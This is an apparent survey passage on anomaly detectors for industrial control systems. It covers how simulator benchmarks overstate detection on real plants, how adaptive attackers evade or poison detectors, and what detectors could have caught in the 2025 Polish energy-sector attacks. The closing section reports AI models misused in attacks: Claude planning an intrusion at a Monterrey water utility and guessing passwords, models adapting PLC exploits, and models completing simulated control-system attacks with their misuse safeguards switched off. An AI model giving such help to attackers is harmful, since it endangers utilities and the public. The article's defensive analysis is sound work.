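| Earlier readings replayed | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.17 |

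Over the seven disturbances that ran on both processes, the neural family's average fell from 0.49 on the simulator to 0.04 on the sodium loop, the lowest of any family. The causal family's average fell from 0.83 to 0.29, and the dependency family's from 0.69 to 0.15. The classical family's average fell from 0.86 to 0.72, entirely because of the oscillating flow. Testing the two neural detectors only on the simulator would have suggested that at least one could catch sensor drift perfectly, but on the loop neither flagged more than about a tenth of the altered samples.

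The table takes the best result from each family separately for each disturbance, so an operator who installed a single classical detector could not count on all seven perfect scores. The classical family also had more chances to score well, because it has four detectors and the neural family has two.

No family detected the replayed readings. This is unsurprising because the process hardly changes, so readings from half an hour ago look much like current ones. An attacker usually replays old readings to hide a change in the process, as in BATADAL, and sensors outside the attacker's control may then contradict the replayed ones. Blakely's altered recordings, however, contained no hidden change to detect.

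### Why one detector misses what another catches

Change-point detection can miss an attack that shifts every reading by the same amount, because its scoring rule uses only changes and variance. For each channel, it calculates a weighted sum of the change since the last reading (weight 0.5), the change in that change (0.3) and the recent variance (0.2). Suppose a thermometer reads 200, 201, 200 and 202 degrees, and an attacker adds 10 to every reading. The readings become 210, 211, 210 and 212, but the changes are still +1, −1 and +2 and the variance is the same, so the score is too. When Blakely shifted related channels on the sodium loop in this way, change-point detection had an AUC of 0.500, no better than guessing.

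A sensor stuck at an abnormal value is even harder for this method to detect. A working sensor always shows some noise, while a stuck one never changes, so change-point detection gives it a lower anomaly score than a healthy sensor. The method's AUC on this disturbance was about 0.44. PCA, which compares the readings' levels with normal levels, had an AUC of 1.000.

The choice of baselines therefore strongly affected the study's conclusions. Blakely's slides from April 2026 list eight detectors, but only change-point detection belongs to the classical family as later defined, and the list omits PCA, Hotelling's T² and the isolation forest. Without those three, no detector would have flagged more than about a tenth of the altered samples for either the consistent shift or the stuck sensors on the sodium loop, and Blakely might have concluded that these attacks were nearly undetectable.

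The autoencoder's AUC on stuck sensors was 0.965, but in tier 2 the best neural detector flagged only 10 percent of the altered samples within the budget. Blakely does not say which tier the AUC refers to, so the two figures may come from different tiers. Even so, a high AUC does not guarantee good results at a fixed threshold, as GDN's results on SWaT also show. With a budget of 0.1 percent, a few unusual moments in normal operation can push the threshold above most attack scores.

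### How much weight the neural scores can bear

The comparison was a limited test of neural detectors. Blakely tested only two, neither of which used a sensor graph or a transformer, and never tuned their settings. The autoencoder compresses its inputs to four numbers, whether it monitors 53 channels or 143. PCA keeps as many directions as it needs to explain 95 percent of the variation, so it adapts to a larger plant automatically. An autoencoder with a wider middle layer might have done better on the sodium loop. The tested autoencoder's AUC also varied noticeably between five training runs because of the random starting weights.

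A detector that flags a low share of samples may also still catch the attack. If a disturbance affects every sample for an hour and a detector flags 12 percent of them, the detector raises about 14 flags in that hour, and one may be enough to alert an operator. But 12 percent is an average, so the detector might flag every sample in one attack out of eight and miss the other attacks completely. Blakely does not report how many disturbances each detector flagged at least once.

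The test was easier than real use for all the detectors because their training data included the unaltered version of the same hours in which Blakely later tested them. Blakely also set the thresholds on training data, so the false-positive rate on future data could be far above the target, as it was for the neural detectors on SWaT. Training on the test period could also favour families with more flexible models, which can fit that period more closely, but Blakely did not measure this effect.

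The study also cannot separate the effect of simulation from the effect of changing the process. A chemical plant and a sodium loop differ in many ways, so a simulated sodium loop might have been as difficult as the real one. Blakely reduced this problem by altering only temperatures, pressures, flows, levels and the commands that affect them, not chemical composition. This made the disturbances comparable, but most detectors still monitored all the channels of each process.

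Blakely divided the recording into segments, and the sodium loop was in a steady state in 96.4 percent of them. The recording included no start-ups or shutdowns. Simple methods suit such data because what counts as normal barely changes. Blakely expects neural networks to do better than simple methods in plants that often change their operating conditions, since a network can learn how normal readings depend on those conditions, but the study provides no evidence for or against this.

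### Do the rankings carry over?

Even if simulator scores are too high, they could still help an operator choose between detectors. To test this, Blakely ranked ten detectors on the simulator and again on the plant, using their results across all four tiers at the 0.1 percent budget. He compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.54, and about 22 percent of the pairs changed order.

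This helps somewhat, but the evidence is weak. With tier 2 alone, the average correlation over five budgets fell to 0.23, which could easily arise by chance. Blakely therefore claims a positive association but not statistical significance.

Blakely's detector rankings for different disturbances on the same process had a median correlation of 0.42 on the sodium loop and 0.48 on the simulator. For the same disturbance on the two processes, the median correlation was 0.60. The best detector depended more on the attack than on the plant, so a detector chosen because it handles known attacks well may be a poor choice for a new one.

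### Thirty methods on a distillation plant

A larger comparison, *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023), had already found a gap between the simulated process and real data, though for faults rather than attacks. It first tested 27 methods on the simulator, and all had an F1 above 0.9. Eight of them, an untrained network and seven trained detectors, had the same score of 0.9333. All eight probably flagged every sample, which would give that score if seven-eighths of the samples were faulty.

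Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, then ran 26 deep-learning methods and four classical ones on both the simulator and real data. The real data come from one small distillation plant in Straubing, Germany, although Blakely describes them as coming from two pilot plants. The plant has 34 sensors and actuators and separated different liquids in three sets of runs. Its faults, some of which staff caused deliberately, included clogged equipment, overheating and operating errors. The scores in the table come from *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026).

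| F1 | Simulator | Butanol and water | Ethers | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 30 methods | 0.859 | 0.538 | 0.629 | 0.428 |
| Best deep-learning method | 0.911 | 0.624 | 0.718 | 0.531 |
| Best classical method | 0.863 | 0.588 | 0.666 | 0.463 |

The area under the precision–recall curve fell even further, from an average of 0.906 on the simulator to 0.361 on the real data. With ordinary per-sample scoring, guessing would get about 0.41 for butanol, 0.36 for the ethers and 0.25 for water, while the methods averaged 0.376, 0.491 and 0.216. The comparison is approximate because Hartung and colleagues used a version that measures overlap between alarms and faults. Still, it suggests the typical method did little better than guessing in two of the three sets of runs.

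They attribute the gap to three features of real plants. Faults develop gradually rather than in a sudden step. Control loops partly compensate for faults, so a clogged pipe may make the pump work harder while the flow looks normal. Real sensors are also 5 to 20 times noisier than simulated ones. The first two features matter less in Blakely's study, because the disturbances had the same design on both processes and no controller could respond to them. Noise and ordinary variation in the sodium loop are therefore plausible reasons for its lower scores, but Blakely did not test any explanation.

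The two studies reach different conclusions about neural networks. Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep learning outperforms classical methods on real data, and a deep-learning method did have the best F1 in each set of runs. But they tested 26 deep-learning methods and only four classical ones, which gave deep learning more chances at the top score. The best deep-learning method averaged an F1 of 0.590 over the three sets, only slightly above the best classical method's 0.562. The classical methods had the highest average area under the precision–recall curve of any group.

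Tuning may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Hartung and colleagues allowed each method up to 24 hours of computing, including a search for good settings, whereas Blakely used one configuration throughout. The evidence that simulator scores overstate performance on real plants is therefore stronger than the evidence that classical methods beat neural ones there.

Hartung and colleagues also found much less stable rankings. An LSTM forecaster ranked 28th of 30 on the simulator, first on two of the three real datasets, and 28th on the other. Blakely suggests that the rankings changed because each dataset had different faults, which would fit the finding that a detector's rank depends more on the attack than on the plant.

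A laboratory plant in Kaiserslautern that distils one batch of liquid at a time provides similar evidence. In *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025) report that methods with excellent results on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process did very poorly in preliminary tests at the plant, though they give no scores. They point out that simulated data remain essentially predictable even with artificial noise added.

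*NoBOOM*, a 2025 collection of chemical-process datasets, includes recordings from laboratory and pilot plants and from a running process at BASF. Researchers could also apply Blakely's disturbances to these recordings to find out whether the neural detectors' poor results are specific to the sodium loop.

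## Attackers who adapt to the detector

An attacker can launch an attack that is new to the detector without knowing anything about the detector. The 36 attacks that iTrust recorded on SWaT, for example, did not depend on which software was monitoring the plant. An adaptive attacker poses a harder test by studying the detector and changing the attack until it raises no alarm. A detector that catches every attack on a fixed list may still miss one altered to evade it. If the operator then lowers the alarm threshold, the attacker can alter the attack again.

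*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) classifies adversarial attacks by when they happen. In evasion, the attacker alters the input to a trained detector so that an attack looks normal. In poisoning, the attacker alters the data the detector learns from. Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. A white-box attacker knows its design, weights and training data, a grey-box attacker knows some of these, and a black-box attacker knows none.

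Ennaji and colleagues consider evasion the more realistic threat because poisoning requires access to the training process. But their paper is about computer networks in general. A plant's detector learns from the plant's own sensors, so an attacker who controls one sensor may already be able to tamper with the training data.

### Hiding from a trained detector

An attacker who wants to hide from a detector that reads process data has to falsify its inputs, and falsifying a few sensors may not be enough. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) found in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* that replaying old readings increased the number of alarms if the attacker could alter less than 95 percent of the signals, because the replayed readings did not fit the rest. In a plant with 51 signals, like SWaT, the attacker would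 have to alter at least 49 to avoid this. The replayed readings that Blakely tested on the sodium loop escaped detection, but there was no change in the process to hide. Erba and colleagues also tested attacks that need fewer signals, and these worked against autoencoders, LSTMs and convolutional networks.

Keeping a detector's design secret limits how well attackers can evade it but doesn't stop them. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attacker against five neural detectors on a testbed that mixes liquids. The attacker reduced the detectors' recall by 17 to 28 percent with no knowledge of them, by 29 to 69 percent with partial knowledge, and by as much as 99.95 percent with full knowledge.

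Some attackers need much less control. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) assumes an attacker who has no access to the detector and can change only the timing of their own network traffic. Detection fell for connections with enough packets but hardly changed for the rest.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a far more powerful attacker, an insider who knows everything about the neural detector and can alter all data travelling between the PLCs and their sensors and actuators. The detector forecast readings with an LSTM and tracked the errors with cumulative sums, much as AICrit does. Its accuracy fell from 89 to 29 percent on SWaT and from 71 to 32 percent on WADI.

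These figures are weaker evidence that attackers can hide their attacks than they appear, because the attacker also altered normal readings to cause false alarms. In the SWaT test with the lowest accuracy, recall fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, while the published scores imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 5 to about 78 percent. Recall fell furthest in a milder test, to 0.50. Many false alarms would still help an attacker, since operators might switch the detector off.

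Jia and colleagues worked with recorded data and did not examine whether the altered attacks could still break the plant. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that found it difficult to cause significant physical damage while evading a neural detector, and gives this as a reason an attacker might turn to poisoning.

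### Attack data in the training set

A normal-only detector treats everything in its training data as normal. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those data contain attacks. Attacks could enter the data accidentally, if staff fail to label an attack or merge recordings carelessly, or deliberately, if an intruder changes the readings stored in the historian. The attacker in the study knows roughly how the detector works and can alter its training data, but does not interfere with the running detector.

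Ozbek and colleagues trained 11 detectors on SWaT data that they had contaminated in three ways: by adding randomly chosen attack samples, by adding the attack samples closest to the average normal reading, or by adding noise to normal samples. The amounts were 1, 3, 5 and 10 percent of the normal training data. For most detectors, 1 percent is about 2,800 samples, or 46 minutes of attack readings. The table shows F1 with clean training data and in the worst of the 12 contaminated conditions.

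| Detector | What it checks | Clean F1 | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | How well it can rebuild 30 successive readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How densely training samples surround the new one | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to the nearest training samples | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | How well it can rebuild one sample | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training sample | 0.85 | 0.20 |
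| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | How well a linear model can rebuild one sample | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | How common each signal's value is | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance to clusters of training samples | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits isolate the sample | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from the centre of the data | 0.73 | 0.60 |

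Randomly chosen attack samples did the most damage overall. When they made up just 1 percent of the training data, the local outlier factor, the angle-based detector and nearest neighbours each lost more than half of their F1. In their worst conditions, these three scored no better than the 0.22 of a detector that flags every sample. All three compare a new sample with the most similar ones in the training data. Once that data includes a few seconds of an attack, the rest of the attack has close neighbours and looks normal. PCA, the histograms, the SVM and the isolation forest rely on a summary of the whole dataset, which changes little when a small share of the samples are odd.

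The neural detectors fell in between. The LSTM autoencoder had the highest clean score but dropped to 0.44 with only 1 percent random attack samples. The plain autoencoder declined gradually and reached 0.57 at 10 percent. Both had an advantage because Ozbek and colleagues tried hundreds of settings for each and selected the final ones partly for how well they withstood one type of contamination, but left most of the other detectors at or near their default settings. Noise had little effect on any detector, although the study tested only one noise level.

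An operator who chose by F1 score without contamination would have picked the LSTM autoencoder, which lost half of that score at the lowest contamination level. PCA's F1 score started 0.07 lower but never fell by more than 0.05, and PCA trained in 1.5 seconds instead of 140. The comparison is approximate because the LSTM autoencoder's test used a different part of the recording and scored windows instead of single samples.

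The added attack samples came from the same attacks as the test samples. For 10 of the 11 detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the recording at random, second by second. With 1 percent contamination, the training data would therefore include roughly one in every 20 seconds of each attack, which is close to the worst case for neighbour-based methods. The study shows that contamination can hide an attack already in the archive, but whether it would also hide a novel attack is an open question.

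The test was lenient in other respects. Ozbek and colleagues set each threshold using clean data with labelled attacks, which a plant rarely has. In a detector such as AICrit, which sets its limits from normal data alone, one unnoticed attack could raise a limit enough to let later attacks through. Also, no one designed the added samples to mislead a particular detector. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which deliberate poisoning did distort PCA, so PCA may not remain as stable against an expert attacker as it did in this test.

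### Detectors that keep learning

Some detectors retrain regularly on new readings to keep up with changes in the plant. Kravchik and colleagues studied how an attacker who controls a single sensor and cannot reach the archive could poison such detectors. The sensor's false readings go to both the PLC and the detector. Only readings that raise no alarm enter the training data, so the poisoned readings must go unnoticed. However, they assume that the attacker knows the detector completely and knows when it retrains.

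Researchers used poisoning to try to hide seven SWaT attacks from an autoencoder. Each attack falsifies a tank level, and the autoencoder monitored only three or four signals per attack. Poisoning hid all seven attacks when the autoencoder processed two readings at a time. It hid six when the autoencoder processed 30 at a time and had a stricter threshold for three of the attacks.

Recorded data doesn't show how a process responds to false readings, so Kravchik and colleagues repeated the test on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process. Before poisoning, four attacks triggered between 73 and 349 alerts each. Afterwards, three of them triggered none, and the fourth triggered 71, but only just before the process shut down, too late to help an operator.

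However, poisoning the simulator was much harder than poisoning recorded data. The controllers responded to the false readings and disturbed other signals, and the poisoning could shut the process down too early. One of the two poisoning methods was too unpredictable to use. A study based only on recordings, such as Ozbek and colleagues', cannot reveal these difficulties. But an intruder who edits the historian would not face them, because the running process never receives the edited values.

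### Measuring the harm an attacker can hide

If an attacker adapts successfully to every threshold, recall is zero for every detector, and F1 cannot show which one is better. In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed measuring how much harm an attacker can do without setting off an alarm. They plot two quantities for each threshold. The vertical axis shows the largest hidden deviation per unit of time in something that matters for safety, such as a tank level. The horizontal axis shows the expected time between false alarms,

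E[T_fa] = T_E / n_FA

where T_E is the length of a test without attacks and n_FA is the number of false alarms in it. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets the attacker do more hidden harm. The better of two detectors allows less harm for the same time between false alarms.

Urbina and colleagues built a detector for the stage of a water-treatment testbed that controls the water's acidity. It caught every ordinary attack they launched, but an attacker assumed to know its model and threshold could avoid detection. When the detector used a linear model, this attacker could push the pH below 5, acidic enough to damage membranes and pipes, in less than three minutes without raising an alarm. With the most detailed nonlinear model, the attack took more than five minutes. Operators can compare these times with how long their staff need to notice a problem and respond.

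The measure also shows the value of cumulative sums. With slack b and threshold h, a cumulative-sum detector lets the sizes of the residuals add up to at most h + n·b over n seconds without raising an alarm. A rule that checks each residual separately against a limit τ lets them add up to n·τ. With b = 2 mm, h = 60 mm and τ = 10 mm, the totals after one minute are 180 mm for the cumulative sum and 600 mm for the separate checks.

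Urbina and colleagues compared both kinds of rule on a water tank with 300 mm between its high mark and the point of overflow. With separate checks, the attacker could make the tank overflow unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. Cumulative sums kept the hidden error below 300 mm with one false alarm every 170 minutes. That is eight or nine a day from one tank, nearly three times the number Blakely allowed for the whole sodium loop. This false-alarm rate is also a rough estimate, because eight hours of normal operation would contain only about three such alarms.

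Hidden harm is a better measure than F1 for a safety-critical plant. F1 gives a missed second of a harmless attack the same weight as a missed second just before a tank overflows. Hidden harm is expressed in physical units, which engineers can compare with a safety limit. The comparisons of neural detectors described so far used F1, AUC or counts of detected attacks, so their results cannot be compared with a safety limit.

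The measure takes more work because someone has to decide what counts as harm and search for the worst undetected attack. A weak search makes a detector look safer than it is. Urbina and colleagues add that data from real plants are best for estimating false alarms but don't allow free experiments with attacks, while simulators allow those experiments but are worse for estimating false alarms. The harm from an undetected attack may also have no limit, since an attacker who controls all sensors and actuators can report exactly what the model expects while driving the plant into any state.

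### Defences and their costs

Invariant rules can run beside a neural detector, and Jia and colleagues tested this combination against an attacker who knew about it. SWaT's 23 hand-written rules caught 88 percent of the altered samples, and the neural detector had an accuracy of 86 percent on those that passed. When the attacker took the rules into account, accuracy fell to 40 percent, even though the attacker could learn only whether data passed the rules. A single rule was involved in 71 percent of the catches and seven rules never caught anything, so a better set might be harder to evade. Experts need time to write one, although tools such as GeCo can derive readable formulas from data.

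Sensors that report to the detector over a separate channel would make it harder for an attacker to falsify everything at once. Results from Erba and colleagues support this indirectly, since their attack with replayed readings failed when even a small share of the signals remained genuine. Separate channels require extra equipment and wiring to install and maintain. Kravchik and colleagues warn that duplicate sensors protect against faults but not against a targeted attack, because the duplicates usually share a location and a supplier, which lets an attacker reach them all.

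A related approach identifies each sensor by its characteristic noise. According to an abstract on CPS-VO, an online research library, this method recognised many sensors with more than 90 percent accuracy on SWaT and WADI. It also caught attacks designed to raise no alarm in statistical detectors. Those attacks targeted a different kind of detector, so the result does not show whether the method would catch an attacker who knew about it.

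Automatically vetting the training data gives only limited protection against poisoning. Kravchik and colleagues' detector rejected any reading that raised an alarm, but an attacker who knew this still succeeded. Lowering the detector's threshold made poisoning harder for the same attacker, and on SWaT the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false positives. A longer input window also made poisoning harder, but it reduced average F1 from 0.85 to between 0.82 and 0.83. Staff could also review new data by hand, but this delays retraining and leaves the detector out of date for longer.

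Adversarial training adds altered attacks to the training data so that the detector learns to recognise them. Jia and colleagues tried a version of this by training separate classifiers to distinguish altered data from original data. On SWaT, a neural classifier was nearly perfect on the kind of alteration it had trained on but often had an F1 of zero on others. A random forest trained on the mildest alterations recognised all the stronger ones. Subtle examples were also more useful than crude ones in the gas-pipeline experiment. Jia and colleagues did not test these classifiers against an attacker who adapts to them. Ennaji and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier versions of adversarial training for depending on known attack patterns and for the resources that retraining requires.

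Using several different detectors seems to help more against poisoning than against evasion. Erba and colleagues' evasion attacks worked on three types of neural network. Kravchik and colleagues tested poisoned data made for an autoencoder on a convolutional detector, and the poisoning failed in all 70 tests, though it did shrink the residuals.

In another test, an attacker had to fool a pair of detectors with different window lengths. On artificial signals, poisoning took 8 samples for one detector alone and 5 for the other, but 62 for the pair. The pair delayed the attack but did not stop it. Since either detector could raise the alarm, an operator would also have to deal with the false alarms of both.

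## Real intrusions into control systems and what a detector could have seen

Recent intruders in real plants seem to have faced fewer obstacles than the adaptive attackers in research studies. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, says that attackers sabotaged at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a large heat-and-power plant and a manufacturing company on 29 December 2025. The team's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds a smaller heat-and-power plant, which took more than three months to investigate.

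Neither investigation describes an intrusion detector on the control networks, so we can only infer what one would have detected. The exception is the large plant, where security software on ordinary computers raised an alarm.

### Eleven days inside a heat plant

The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The intruders reached it from a wind farm, through a private mobile-data network that the grid operator uses to communicate with power producers. Any device on that network could contact any other. The heat plant was connected to it through a controller with a built-in modem. The controller still had its default password and had access to the plant's control network.

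The last two columns of the table are inferred from CERT Polska's timeline.

| December 2025 | What the intruders did | Sign in network traffic | Sign in process data |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 18th | Tried to log in to the plant's firewall | Failed logins from inside the plant | None |
| 21st, a Sunday | Searched the internal network for devices | One device contacting many others | None |
| 22nd | Tried to reach two computers by remote desktop | Unusual connections | None |
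| 25th | Connected to three Siemens PLCs | New connections to PLCs | Probably none |
| 29th, from about 5:30 a.m. | Stopped the PLCs and locked them with passwords | Commands to the PLCs | Turbine and water treatment stop at about 7 a.m. |

A normal-only detector that read network traffic would probably have flagged the search on 21 December, eight days before the shutdown. It would not have needed a neural network, because a list of permitted connections, which CERT Polska recommends for such gateways, should catch a controller that suddenly contacts every address it can reach. But the detector would have needed a copy of traffic from inside the plant. The intruders came in through the controller's own modem, so a detector that monitored only the link through the main firewall could have missed most of the activity.

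A detector that read process data would have detected nothing until the PLCs stopped, and by then the operators could see the problem. They reset the PLCs and reloaded backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

Contractors were working at the plant, so staff first blamed them for the shutdown and reported it only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the other attacks that day. Operators could have dismissed a detector's alarms for the same reason, since maintenance also produces new connections and changes to PLCs. A search of the whole network on a Sunday would have been harder to attribute to maintenance.

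An alarm might still have helped after the shutdown. Staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30 a.m., but the intruders stayed until about 10:10. If a detector had traced the commands to the gateway controller, staff could have disconnected the controller before starting the repairs.

A separate copy of the traffic would also have helped the investigators. Resetting the PLCs erased their logs, and the intruders wrecked the gateway controller before leaving. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran older software that kept its logs through a reset.

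### Wind and solar sites that lost contact

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers targeted the unmanned substations that connect each farm to the grid. They damaged controllers, in many cases by installing corrupted firmware (the built-in software that runs a device). The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

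The attackers had been at some sites for at least three weeks before the damage. On 8 December they changed settings on some of the computers that display a substation's status. On 25 December they searched the network and tried to log in at every site that used one manufacturer's controllers. A network detector at those sites could therefore have raised an alarm four days before the damage, and at a few of them perhaps three weeks before.

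Such a detector would have needed a way to send alarms without going through the site's firewall. The attackers had administrator rights on the firewall at each site, which also handled remote access, and they reset these devices on the day of the attack, so an alarm sent through them might never have arrived. Nobody was on site, so a warning light in the substation would not have helped either.

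Detectors that compare sensor readings would have done badly here, since the farms' output gave no sign of an attack. The loss of contact was the clearest signal, and a simple alarm for missing data would have caught it, though only after the damage was done. Designers can easily discard this signal. ISTGPT, for example, interpolates missing data, which is harmless on a benchmark but could hide a failed controller in a real plant.

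### A tripwire at the large plant

The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska found signs of intruders there from spring 2025, up to nine months before the attack. It could not confirm that the same group was responsible for the activity in the first half of the year and in late 2025. The intruders stole passwords and looked for computers with "scada" in their names. They then tried to erase data across the organisation's network.

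Much of this looked like ordinary work because the intruders used the same remote-desktop route and intermediate computers as staff and, in the earlier period, mostly kept to business hours. A detector that learned only when and how computers normally connect could easily have accepted these sessions. Some later logins came from foreign addresses or an anonymity network, and a simple rule might have flagged those.

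If the plant had installed a detector on that network in the summer of 2025 and trained it only on data assumed to be normal, that data might have been contaminated by the intruders' sessions, like the SWaT data that Ozbek and colleagues tested.

Endpoint software, which monitors the programs running on each computer, had planted decoy files that no legitimate program should modify, and it blocked the erasing program when the decoys began to change. By then the program had started on more than 100 machines. The decoy rule was very simple, but it caught a novel program that belonged to no known family of malware and that antivirus signatures had missed. The intruders tried again with a slightly modified version the same day and failed again.

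The endpoint software had also detected a probable attempt to steal passwords months earlier, but intruders were active in the network at the end of the year.

Control equipment can rarely use this defence because PLCs have little room for extra software. At the large plant, a detector that monitored only the PLCs' traffic or the process data would probably have detected nothing, because the damage was confined to the plant's computers.

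### Siemens controllers in the United States

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes a campaign that was still in its preparatory stage in August 2026. The five US agencies report that attackers were looking for poorly protected PLCs in sectors such as water, energy and food. The attackers used AI-generated scripts that were disguised as legitimate monitoring tools and could read and change a PLC's memory and control program. The agencies believe the attackers were studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They report no physical damage and do not say how long the activity had been going on. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) describes the attackers as unidentified.

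Reading a PLC's memory does not affect the pumps and valves, so a process-data detector would have nothing abnormal to detect at this stage. A network detector has a better chance. The agencies advise operators to look for connections from computers that engineers do not use for programming, and for changes made outside planned maintenance. Activity at odd hours or from unexpected countries is another warning sign. The agencies also recommend intrusion detection designed for control systems, with a baseline of normal behaviour. Because this is advice rather than a test, it does not show how many of the intrusions such a detector would catch.

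A script disguised as a monitoring tool is harder to detect because real monitoring tools also read the same values repeatedly, so its pattern of requests may look normal. A detector could still identify the script by its network address, unless the attacker runs it from a computer that already has permission to contact the PLC. A changed control program might then look like routine engineering work. To tell the difference, a detector would need the plant's work orders, which are in neither the network traffic nor the process data.

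Many of the PLCs at risk can be reached directly from the internet, and the agencies warn that owners who rely on outside contractors may not know this. An owner who doesn't know about the connection is unlikely to have a detector monitoring it.

Other attackers did cause disruption that summer. Cybersecurity Dive reports that suspected Iran-linked hackers targeted water and wastewater utilities in 12 US states, where they changed passwords and temporarily left operators unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities briefly suspended water service or had sewage floods. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) connects those attacks with earlier US warnings about Iranian hackers, but the August advisory does not attribute the Siemens campaign to anyone.

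### How the benchmarks differ

SWaT's attacks begin with a false reading or command, when the intruder is already inside. At the smaller Polish plant, 11 days passed between the first reported activity and the shutdown. Those days offered the best chance to prevent harm, but testing a detector on SWaT's process data doesn't measure whether it can notice an intruder at that stage.

The Polish attackers also disabled equipment by stopping controllers, corrupting firmware and locking staff out. In a typical SWaT attack, by contrast, the attacker reports a false tank level and lets the PLC respond to it. CERT Polska describes no forged sensor readings. Much of the research on neural detectors concerns subtle contradictions between readings, and these cases may have involved no such contradictions.

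Process-data detectors could still matter against an attacker who damages a turbine or contaminates water while hiding the change from operators.

Known cases may also underrepresent attacks of that kind. Operators notice erased data and disabled controllers, but they could mistake a slow manipulation for a worn sensor. Even the shutdown at the smaller plant might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake if other sites had not been attacked the same day.

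### AI assistance to attackers

The agencies behind the Siemens advisory say that AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to build working attack tools for control systems. The clearest published example is an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them AI-written scripts. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan and carry out the intrusion, and OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data.

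The attacker had shown no previous interest in control systems. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude identified a server that connected that network to the industrial equipment and classified it as a valuable target. Claude then prepared lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control network.

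A detector could have helped here too, although this is again inference, because a fixed limit on failed logins easily flags a long run of them. The tank levels and pump states would have shown no sign of the attack, since the attacker never reached the equipment.

Dragos found no new techniques for attacking control systems. In its view, AI made the intruder faster and supplied knowledge that the intruder lacked. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has an interest in arguing that prevention alone is becoming less effective. Its finding that the attack used no new techniques is more convincing, because exaggerating the novelty would have suited its business better.

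AI-written code can also be poor. At the Polish manufacturer, CERT Polska found a data-erasing script with one function that a language model had probably written. The function contained nonsensical comments and was slower than overwriting the whole file.

To test how much human help AI still needed, researchers at the security company Forescout asked Claude to adapt a known attack on one PLC model to a similar model from the same manufacturer, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could crash the second PLC but not take control of it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, but only after researchers steered it away from several dead ends. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that the work took a total of eight hours and 32 minutes and that using the models cost $535.74.

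Claude later broke the PLC while trying to improve the attack. This was a failure for Forescout, but it might satisfy a saboteur. The attackers in Poland deliberately left devices unable to start, which takes less skill than controlling a process precisely.

Forescout's result probably understates what AI could do by the end of 2026, because newer models are much stronger. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one of them a seven-step attack on a control system. Performance kept improving as the models were given more computing time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the previously unsolved control-system exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated networks were small and undefended,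 and the model started with access to them.

The next test removed some of those advantages. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The designers had not planted a way in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the public would not necessarily get the same help from them.

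### More attacks, but how many new types?

AI can make novel attacks more common without inventing a new technique. If it helps more people attack control systems, more plants will face attacks that are new to their detectors. AI can also rewrite a script quickly, so a signature that matches one version's exact code may miss the next.

Rewriting a script does not necessarily change what it does on the network. An intruder still has to find the PLCs, connect to them and send commands. A network detector that flags unfamiliar connections could therefore catch many rewritten versions of the same attack. A supervised detector is more vulnerable to rewritten scripts because it may have learned incidental features of the scripts in its training data, as Hakim and colleagues' models did with missing port numbers.

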